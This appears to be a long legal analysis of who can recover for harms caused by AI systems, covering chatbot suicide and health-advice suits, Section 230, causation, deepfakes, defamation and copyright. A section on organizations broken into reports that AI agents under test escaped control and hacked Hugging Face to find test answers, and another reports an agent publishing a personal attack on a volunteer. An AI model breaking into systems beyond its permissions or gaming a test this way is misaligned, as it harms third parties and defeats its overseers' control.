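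In January 2026, before any jury heard the case, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle it, along with suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court papers did not disclose the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or ask to reopen the case. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges don't have to follow it.

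Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and the case is still pending. Their *First Amended Complaint, Raine v. OpenAI* alleges defective design and failure to warn users, each under both strict liability and negligence. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years.

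Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge put *Raine* and about a dozen similar suits under joint management in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). This lets one judge decide the legal questions the suits share, but each family keeps its own claim, unlike in a class action. The lawyers who requested this described eight of the suits, five of which were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

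More suits followed, including four that reached the San Francisco court in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these four will probably join the group. One of them is over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father and relatives of other people who died were still suing OpenAI as of December 1, 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

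Some of the other suits are closer to Ana's claim against the pharmacy. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off the medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor blames the chatbot for persuading him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. If these claimants can prove their accounts, their losses are clearly of a kind that tort law compensates.

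Compensation for psychological harm is harder to get without a physical injury. Tech Observer reports that Paul Hebert sued OpenAI in May 2026 over what he calls documented psychological harm from several months of using ChatGPT. He claims both product defect and emotional distress. A diagnosed illness that needed treatment would strengthen his case, because courts take it more seriously than ordinary unhappiness.

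### Product, service or speech

A user injured by a chatbot has reason to argue that it is a product, because the maker of a defective product can be strictly liable, while a service provider is normally liable only for carelessness. The difference is smaller in practice. To decide whether a design is defective, courts often ask whether a safer one was feasible, which is close to asking whether the company was careless.

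Courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product and that its publisher had no duty to check them. The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. They added that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product.

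A chatbot that gives advice resembles both the mushroom book and the chart. In *Garcia*, Conway separated the app's design from what the chatbots said. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the app counts as a product under the ruling if the defect lies in its design and not in the ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained, among other things, that the app didn't check users' ages, which is clearly a matter of design.

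The line is harder to draw in Ana's case. She could argue that the pharmacy's chatbot had a design defect because it wasn't connected to a list of drug interactions. The pharmacy would reply that wrong information about two medicines hurt her, just as wrong information about mushrooms hurt the people in *Winter*. Ana's argument seems stronger because the book's publisher printed the same text for everybody, while the pharmacy built a machine to answer each customer's question. But a judge could reasonably side with the pharmacy.

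In 2023 a California state court handling suits against social media companies decided that their platforms were not products, but it let the young users sue for negligence. If the judge in *Raine* takes the same view, the parents can continue with their negligence claims and will have to prove that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI has already argued in another case, before a Florida federal court in October 2026, that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The claimants there are suing over a mass shooting, not their own use of the chatbot.

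AI companies also argue that a chatbot's words are speech, which the First Amendment protects. Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output of a language model is speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar suits against other media for decades. Her ruling was also provisional. AP's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports that she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, so the argument could have returned later in the case.

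FIRE has a point about the older cases, in which parents failed to hold record companies and game publishers liable for suicides. But singers and game designers don't adapt their work to a particular teenager's replies. A finding that chatbot output is speech also wouldn't settle whether chatbot companies are liable. Law professor Mary Anne Franks notes in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that the Constitution doesn't protect all speech and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

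*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns against reading much into early rulings like Conway's. Goldman, a law professor who is skeptical of these suits, thinks they may give families false hope, but also that they could succeed so well that they "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". The second outcome seems unlikely while the companies can settle.

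### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else wrote, so people defamed on a social network can rarely sue the network. The defense fits a chatbot badly because the company's own system composes the answer. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in the Daily Journal, says the section does not apply to OpenAI because the company "is the publisher of ChatGPT output".

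Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it is even partly responsible for creating. A chatbot that arranges words into a new answer to a particular question seems to create content, though the company could argue that its model learned everything from other people's writing. In a 2023 hearing about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that writes poetry goes beyond what the section protects. The company would have a stronger defense if its chatbot only quoted a web page and linked to it.

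The defendants in *Garcia* relied mainly on free speech and on the claim that the app was not a product, so Conway's decision does not settle how far Section 230 protects AI companies. Courts have allowed some claims to proceed despite Section 230, even where users wrote the content. In November 2025, a California judge again rejected the Section 230 defense in the social media litigation and sent three cases to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*).

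### A one-in-six chance of being a victim

A claimant with a recognized injury must still prove that the defendant caused it. In a civil case, the claimant must show that this is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%. This standard works badly when an AI system somewhat increases the rate of an already common illness.

Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's users would develop a certain psychiatric illness in a year anyway, but 1,200 do. Chance would normally shift the count by only around 30, so the extra 200 cases are unlikely to be luck. Suppose too that careful studies rule out every explanation except the chatbot. The chance that any one of the 1,200 would otherwise have stayed well is then 200 in 1,200, or one in six. If there is no other evidence, all 1,200 would lose in court, and the company would pay nothing for the 200 illnesses its chatbot caused.

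If 2,100 people fell ill, the chance for each would be 1,100 in 2,100, or 52%. All of them could win, and the company would pay for 1,000 illnesses it didn't cause. In general, if R is the number of actual cases divided by the number expected, the chance that a given case is extra is (R − 1)/R. This is more than one half only if R is more than 2. Some American courts have therefore looked for a doubling of the risk. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied that test to the claims of families who blamed Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, for their children's birth defects.

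The one-in-six figure assumes that the chatbot only adds new cases. It might also make some of the original 1,000 fall ill years earlier. Those people were harmed too, so the true chance would be higher, but we can't tell by how much from the total number of cases. The figure can also be too high if people who are already becoming ill are more likely to turn to chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Many of them would be at risk even without ChatGPT.

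In chatbot cases, unlike most cases about drugs or pollution, the company may have a transcript. If it shows the chatbot telling a user to stop her medication, and she stopped the next day, she can show a probability far above one in six. Transcripts can also help the company, as OpenAI's defense in *Raine* illustrates. They are least useful to someone who became a little more isolated with each conversation and can't point to one that caused the harm. Some scholars would instead have the company pay each sufferer a sixth of the loss, but that would require changing the usual rule.

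### How jurors share out the blame

Even after a victim proves causation, an American jury may have to divide the fault among several parties. Most states reduce the victim's compensation by the victim's own share of the fault. If the loss is $100,000 and the jury finds the victim 10% at fault, the victim gets $90,000. An AI system can't be a party because it is not a legal person, so jurors who blame it must assign that blame to a person or organization instead.

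Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested how people reassign fault when an AI system cannot bear it. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four short stories about accidents involving AI: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Participants first divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that the AI system could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again.

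About 36% of participants blamed the AI system at least once. Three of them initially divided blame for the leaked manuscript in the same way, with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. When they had to reassign the AI's 15%, one gave all of it to the company. Another raised everyone's share roughly in proportion. The third increased the victim's share to 25% and cut the company's to 30%. On a loss of $100,000, this increase in the victim's share would cost the victim $15,000.

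Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved some of that blame to the victim or the user instead of giving it all to the company. Scaling up every share in proportion isn't necessarily unfair to the victim, however, and leaving out the answers that did this, the figure was 26 of 95 (27%). The lower number is better evidence of a problem. But some of these shifts may be reasonable, since in two of the four stories the company had done nothing to cause the harm.

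In the last stage, some participants learned about rules under which a small change in fault has a large effect, such as the rule in a few states that a victim who was even slightly at fault gets nothing. Participants could see on a calculator how much money each party would pay or receive, but they rarely moved their answer across such a threshold. Those who did gave reasons unrelated to the rule or the money. Real jurors hear lawyers and witnesses for days and must agree with one another, so they might shift their answers more or less often than the participants did.

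### What European law counts as damage

The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive, and the new version applies to products marketed from December 9, 2026. It says expressly that software is a product, including AI systems, although it exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business. The manufacturer is strictly liable for a defect. No American state has enacted such a rule for AI products, as Nguyen and colleagues note. The directive covers three kinds of damage to individuals:

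- death or personal injury, including medically recognized damage to psychological health
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes

A person who suffers one of these can also recover the resulting financial losses, such as lost wages. Someone whose AI assistant deletes their family photographs can therefore claim the cost of restoring them. Companies have no claim under the directive, so a firm whose AI agent deletes its customer database can't recover that cost, and the 20,000 firms in the outage would get nothing. According to the preamble, pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability.

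Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules could help Ana, who can't inspect the pharmacy's software, but a one-in-six chance probably doesn't count as "likely".

The preamble also says that information is not a product, so the mushroom problem arises in Europe too. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a painful reaction. The court held that the column did not make the newspaper a defective product. Because a chatbot is software, its maker can't avoid liability as easily as the newspaper did, but the maker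 could still argue that the harm came from information.

For other kinds of loss, Europeans must rely mainly on national tort law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. If a company had breached a relevant duty, courts would in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. Claimants would still have had to show that the output caused the damage, and each country would still have decided which losses were recoverable. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Recoverable losses therefore still depend on the country, and the firms in the outage may have a better claim in France, which has a general duty to repair damage caused by fault, than in Germany.

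### Whether existing tort law can adapt

Scholars disagree about how well tort law can handle AI. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defense of negligence, the ordinary tort of carelessness. He argues that negligence is broad enough to suit general-purpose models, because a court can ask what a careful developer would have done without first deciding whether the model is a product.

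Ramakrishnan would still change the law in two ways. First, developers would owe a duty of care for some economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. You can sue a person who cheats you out of your savings for fraud, even though you lost only money. But if an AI agent does it and its developer didn't intend it to, you may have only a negligence claim, which the rule on pure economic loss defeats. Second, a claimant could reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model does something clearly unsafe or closely analogous to a crime.

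Andrew Selbst, another American law professor, argued in 2020 that AI creates a deeper problem for negligence law, which depends on what people can foresee. A doctor may reasonably follow a diagnostic tool that is right more often than she is. If she can't tell which of its answers are wrong, she isn't careless when she follows a wrong one, and the injured patient may have nobody to sue. Selbst was writing mainly about the people who use AI tools. Ramakrishnan could answer that the patient should sue the developer, but that works only if the developer was careless, and even a carefully tested tool can make mistakes.

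Ramakrishnan's optimism seems largely justified for bodily injury. Within seven months of Garcia's complaint, a judge had applied an old body of law to a new kind of app. The optimism is less justified for the trucking company in the outage or the 1,200 people with a one-in-six chance. They lose under rules that have little to do with AI, and Ramakrishnan's proposed duty would not help the trucking company, because a careless update doesn't resemble a crime.

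Ramakrishnan himself thinks that liability can make developers less willing to look for dangers in their own models, because studying a danger creates a record that claimants can later use to show that the developer knew about it. Yet the public depends heavily on developers to find these dangers. He concludes that the government or independent experts need to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

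## People harmed by systems they never used

Most of the people suing chatbot companies used the chatbot themselves or lost a relative who did. A non-party is someone harmed by an AI system who neither used it nor had a contract with its maker. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot fails to tell Ana that her new medicine causes drowsiness, and she falls asleep at the wheel and hits a cyclist, who breaks a leg. The law clearly recognizes that injury as a loss, but the cyclist has never heard of the chatbot, so the pharmacy may argue that it owed him no duty of care.

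### To whom a company owes care

A company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). A contract can limit this duty but doesn't create it. The classic case on unforeseeable victims is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railway guards helping a man onto a moving train knocked a package from his arms. It contained fireworks, and the explosion toppled some scales onto a woman standing well away from him. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen that the guards' carelessness would endanger her.

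The cyclist is much easier to foresee. In 2007 the highest court in Massachusetts let a similar claim proceed against a doctor who had allegedly failed to warn a patient about the side effects of his medicines. The patient lost consciousness while driving and killed a ten-year-old boy on the sidewalk. Some other states don't allow such claims against doctors.

A different rule applies when the claim is that the defendant failed to stop someone else from causing harm. People generally have no duty to control another adult, even one who is obviously about to hurt someone. Courts make exceptions for special relationships, such as the one between a jailer and a prisoner.

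In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California's student health service that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. In 1980 the same court refused to extend the duty to a county that had released a violent teenager who had said he would kill a child in the neighborhood but hadn't said which one.

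A claimant doesn't need a special relationship if the defendant helped create the danger. In 1970 a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the area. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver, who had nothing to do with the contest. California's Supreme Court held the station liable to the driver's family, although the teenagers had done the dangerous driving.

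When the person in between commits a crime, most courts similarly relieve the defendant of liability only if the crime was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues think AI companies will struggle to call misuse unforeseeable, because many of them have publicly warned about it. But some courts have refused on policy grounds to hold gun makers liable even for foreseeable shootings, and states may well differ over AI in the same way.

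### What a non-party gains and loses without a contract

A company's terms of service don't bind someone who never agreed to them, so clauses that cap the company's liability or send customers to private arbitration don't apply to the cyclist. Because he never used the chatbot, the company also can't argue that his misuse of it should reduce his compensation. If the chatbot counts as a product, he may be able to rely on strict liability, as bystanders in California have been able to do since 1969.

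Popular services have so many users, however, that a company can sometimes argue that the claimant is one of them. In 2024 a federal court in Maryland sent Jeffery Battle's defamation claim against Microsoft to arbitration. Battle alleged that the company's Bing search engine had confused him with a convicted criminal who had almost the same name, a harm unrelated to his own use of Microsoft's services.

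Someone who isn't party to a contract can't sue for its breach, and often has little evidence. An injured user can usually open the app and read the conversation, while the cyclist would need Ana's cooperation or a court order to see it. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which company made it.

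### People killed or injured by a chatbot's user

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old man in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Adams's estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and its partner Microsoft in San Francisco that December. The estate alleges that ChatGPT assured Soelberg that he wasn't mentally ill and encouraged his delusion that his mother was spying on him through a printer. It also alleges that OpenAI has refused to hand over the full conversations.

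The estate can argue that ChatGPT made Soelberg more dangerous, or that OpenAI should have noticed the danger and intervened. The first argument is stronger because it resembles the radio station case and doesn't require a special relationship. The estate would still have to prove that Soelberg would not have killed his mother without the chatbot. The second argument requires a court to view OpenAI somewhat like the psychologist who treated Tarasoff's killer. Soelberg was writing about his mother, Adams, so she was at least identifiable, unlike the child in the 1980 case. No court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI owed her a duty of care.

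OpenAI is fighting the same issue in Florida, where a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The company says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow of one of the men killed says ChatGPT helped him plan the attack, Law360 reports in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If she can prove that, she may not need to show a duty to warn, because her claim would be about what the chatbot did. A woman the gunman injured filed her own federal suit in October 2026, as DeBois reports in *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime* (2026).

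The argument for a duty to warn is stronger in the case of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where a shooter killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account the previous year over violent content. Its staff considered telling the police but decided the case didn't meet the company's threshold. British Columbia has sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco, alleging that a warning could have prevented the shooting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

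A broad duty to warn would produce many false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning to kill someone. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users would flag 900 people who are planning a killing and about a million who are not. If the company reported everyone the filter flagged, only about 1 report in 1,100 would be right, and the police would visit many people who were writing crime novels or venting about their boss. This is a good reason not to require a report for every flag, but a weaker excuse for not reporting a user whose conversations an employee has read and found alarming.

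Even a family that wins may collect only part of its loss. Suppose a California jury values the loss of a father's companionship at $5 million and puts 90% of the blame on the killer and 10% on the chatbot company. The company owes $500,000, and the killer probably can't pay the rest. Some other states don't let a careless company shift blame onto a criminal it should have guarded against.

The same issues will probably come up often. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a personalized plan for murdering her husband. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes a suit in which the state alleges that the chatbot helped users plan multiple killings.

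### People shown in sexualized AI images

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued Musk's company xAI in New York that January. She said that Grok kept making such images of her after she complained, and that one of them used a photograph of her at 14. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that X's terms of service, which she had accepted, required her to bring her claim there. If that argument succeeds, having an account on a social network could limit a person's rights over pictures that strangers make of her. A woman from South Carolina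 filed a proposed class action the same month. In March three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, alleging that someone had used its technology to make sexual images from their photographs.

Older torts fit these claimants' cases poorly. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, and a picture that everyone knows is fake may not count as one. Privacy law is better suited to the exposure of a real secret than to a fabricated image of someone's body. Claims for emotional distress usually require outrageous conduct by the defendant, and xAI can argue that the users chose the victims. But xAI's own system made the pictures, which weakens any defense under Section 230.

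Legislatures have passed laws specifically about sexual deepfakes, but some of these laws don't let the victim sue. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces the removal rule, and the act doesn't let a victim sue for damages if a platform ignores her request. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible.

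California lets victims sue the person who made or shared a sexual deepfake and, since January 2026, anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly assists that conduct. A court can award up to $50,000 without proof of financial loss, or $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. Federal law also lets child victims of certain sexual abuse image crimes claim a fixed $150,000. Both laws require a guilty state of mind, so a claimant suing xAI would want to show that the company knew what Grok was doing and left the feature running. Complaints like St. Clair's could be important evidence of that.

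Minnesota went further and banned AI tools for making fake nudes. According to Bot Mutiny, xAI challenged the law, and a federal appeals court has paused the ban during the appeal in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons.

### People whom a model falsely accuses

Defamation law compensates people for false statements that damage their reputation, even if their only loss is financial. The claimant must show that the defendant communicated the statement to someone else and was at fault for the falsehood. A private person usually has to prove carelessness. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it.

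In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. It answered that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, was accused of embezzling the group's money. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. The journalist checked, realized the answer was wrong and published nothing.

In May 2025, Georgia judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial in *Walters v. OpenAI*. She gave several reasons, each enough to defeat the claim. The journalist had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors and didn't believe the answer, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, and releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes did not prove it. As a public figure, he also had to prove that OpenAI acted with actual malice, which he couldn't do. He also admitted that he had suffered no loss.

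A claimant whose customers believed the false statement would have a much better case. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it. The company says customers canceled their contracts as a result. Wolf River still has to prove fault, which is easier if the defendant leaves an error in place after someone reports it. Before the activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, he had told the company that its AI was making false claims about him. Meta settled within months.

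German law makes it easier to stop a false statement than to get damages for it, because a claimant who only wants the statement stopped doesn't have to prove that the defendant was at fault. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop spreading Grok's false claim that Campact, a campaign group, received taxpayers' money.

An AI agent can also publish an attack by itself. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a volunteer who maintained a piece of software and rejected an agent's contribution. The agent reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its operator had allowed it to blog freely and hadn't read the post. The volunteer could try to show that the operator was careless in letting the agent publish unchecked. But harsh opinions are not defamatory, so he would have to find a false statement of fact in the post.

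### Organizations that AI agents break into

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, its escaped agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. California says about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. The agents got into five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, data or software.

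Hugging Face is the obvious claimant. Its main loss is probably the cost of investigating the intrusion and securing its systems. In an ordinary negligence suit, a court might treat that as pure economic loss, which often can't be recovered. Anti-hacking statutes avoid that problem. Under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a company can generally sue if responding to a break-in cost it at least $5,000 within a year. California's equivalent also covers data owners, so customers whose datasets the agents opened could sue if they had to pay someone to check for tampering. A customer who spent nothing and suffered no other damage would probably have no claim.

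These statutes require intent or knowledge, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. But Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California law in September 2026. It alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Its best evidence may be the timing. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST says OpenAI shut down a compromised internal system on July 5 and resumed testing two days later, and the agents began breaking into Hugging Face within days. That suggests OpenAI knew its agents could misbehave, but it is weaker evidence that anyone knew they would attack another company.

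LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Barring that defense doesn't establish that anyone had the required knowledge. LASST cites a report by the evaluation group METR that some agents, in their written reasoning, described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If human employees had written that, a court might hold their employer responsible for what they did, but no settled rule treats an AI agent's reasoning as the company's knowledge.

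Yao proposes borrowing from the law on employees, under which an employer usually pays for wrongs that workers commit while doing their jobs, but not for those committed on a venture of their own. Under that approach, OpenAI would have a weak defense, because the agents were still trying to pass the test it had set them. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigators should concentrate on managers' decisions, since talk of rogue agents could help the company's defense. This advice seems sound on intent, where only a person's state of mind clearly counts.

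Another weakness in LASST's case is that the agents did not hack LASST itself. It claims it was injured because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and others about the incident. It seeks an injunction but no damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said LASST sued because Hugging Face was taking no action. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Huo reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, and called the attack "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability matters because a claim for carelessness doesn't require intent. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but disclosed only 27 publicly. Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging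 Face hack* (2026) that OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. If the whole industry knows about the risk, it is easier to foresee.

Ramakrishnan proposes a duty of care for economic harm when a model behaves like a serious wrongdoer, and hacking is almost exactly the situation he has in mind. If courts adopted this duty, Hugging Face could also bring a negligence claim.

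### Non-parties with weak claims and with none

Of these four groups, the families of people killed by a chatbot's user have suffered the most serious loss, but they must prove a duty of care and causation. People in sexualized images have better legal protection, though the person easiest to hold liable is often an anonymous user. A person defamed by a chatbot has a realistic claim if other people believed the statement and the company ignored a correction. Hugging Face would have a fairly good claim if it could prove knowledge.

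Other people and businesses that never used the system have no claim at all. A café that loses a week's trade because police closed the street after a shooting can't recover its losses, just as the taekwondo school near the gas leak couldn't. Students on another campus who become afraid to go to class have suffered real harm, but it is too remote for tort law. American defamation law generally doesn't protect the dead, so a family has no claim if a chatbot falsely says their late father committed crimes. And a company that spends $50,000 checking its own computers after reading about Hugging Face can't recover that cost from OpenAI if no agent accessed them.

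## Copyright law: copying, substitution and market dilution

When a developer copies a novelist's books to train a chatbot, it does something that copyright gives her the right to control, even if she has never used the chatbot. But copyright doesn't give her a right to keep her readers. The hardest question in the AI copyright cases is whether the developer is liable for the readers she loses to AI-generated books that don't copy hers.

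### Why a rival who doesn't copy may compete

Copyright protects expression, such as the particular words of a novel or the melody of a song, but not ideas, facts, styles or genres. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), a playwright sued over a film with much the same premise as her hit play, in which the children of a Jewish family and an Irish family marry. A federal appeals court held that anyone may use such a plot and stock characters, so the film didn't infringe even if the filmmakers took them from her play. A writer who studies a best-selling spy novel and then writes their own therefore doesn't infringe its copyright, even if half of the first author's readers switch to the new book.

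To train a model, a developer makes complete copies of books. The text that the model later produces can compete with those books, but it usually contains no protected expression from them. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta didn't dispute that it had copied the books without permission. The case depended on whether fair use, the main American defense to a copyright claim, excused the copying.

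### Fair use and the effect on the market

The Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors when a defendant claims fair use:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the defendant used
- the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value

When judges consider the purpose of a use, they mainly ask whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something different from the original. Google scanned millions of books to build a search tool that showed users only snippets, and an appeals court held in 2015 that this was fair use.

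In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court called the effect on the market the "single most important element of fair use". *The Nation* had obtained former president Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs and printed the most newsworthy parts. *Time*, which had agreed to pay $25,000 for an excerpt, then canceled the deal and refused to pay the $12,500 it still owed, so the publisher could show exactly how much it had lost.

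Copyright law treats sales lost to a substitute differently from sales lost because people no longer want the original. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court said that a parody can destroy demand for the original, as a scathing theater review can, without causing "a harm cognizable under the Copyright Act".

Judges also consider what would happen to the market if everyone were free to do what the defendant did. The defendant must prove fair use, so in principle an author doesn't have to prove that she lost money.

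### One novelist's falling sales

Suppose Ruth has written ten spy novels. She used to sell 10,000 copies a year and now sells 6,000. At $2 in royalties per copy, she has lost $8,000 a year. Suppose too that we could find out why each reader left:

- 100 readers got a chatbot to reproduce long stretches of her books, which cost her $200.
- 2,900 readers bought spy novels written by AI instead, which cost her $5,800.
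- 1,000 readers left because a chain of bookshops closed, which cost her $2,000.

The developer also never paid Ruth for permission to train on her books, a loss that doesn't appear in her sales. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some nonfiction authors $2,500 per book for a three-year license to an AI company. At that price, her ten novels would have earned her $25,000.

The $200 is substitution by copies, which every court counts as market harm, but Ruth may find it hard to prove. Meta had trained Llama not to repeat its training data, and even prompts designed to defeat this training got no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the *Kadrey* authors' books. But A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that one version of Llama had memorized about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, well enough to reproduce short passages at least half the time. They found far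 less memorization of most other books. Ruth's novels probably don't appear on enough web pages for a model to memorize them.

Counting the $25,000 in license fees as harm risks circular reasoning. If training is fair use, the developer owes no fee, so a judge who counts the missing fee as harm has already assumed that training isn't fair use. Courts have partly avoided this problem by counting only fees from markets that exist or are likely to develop. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the oil company Texaco had photocopied journal articles for its scientists. The federal appeals court in New York counted the lost fees because publishers already sold permission through a clearinghouse.

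The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in a brief that a market for training licenses exists, citing deals such as the one between *The New York Times* and Amazon. Professor Matthew Sag (2026), in an amicus brief supporting neither side, replies that licensing content "at internet scale is impossible", and that a deal for access to an archive, or to avoid a lawsuit, doesn't prove there is a broader market.

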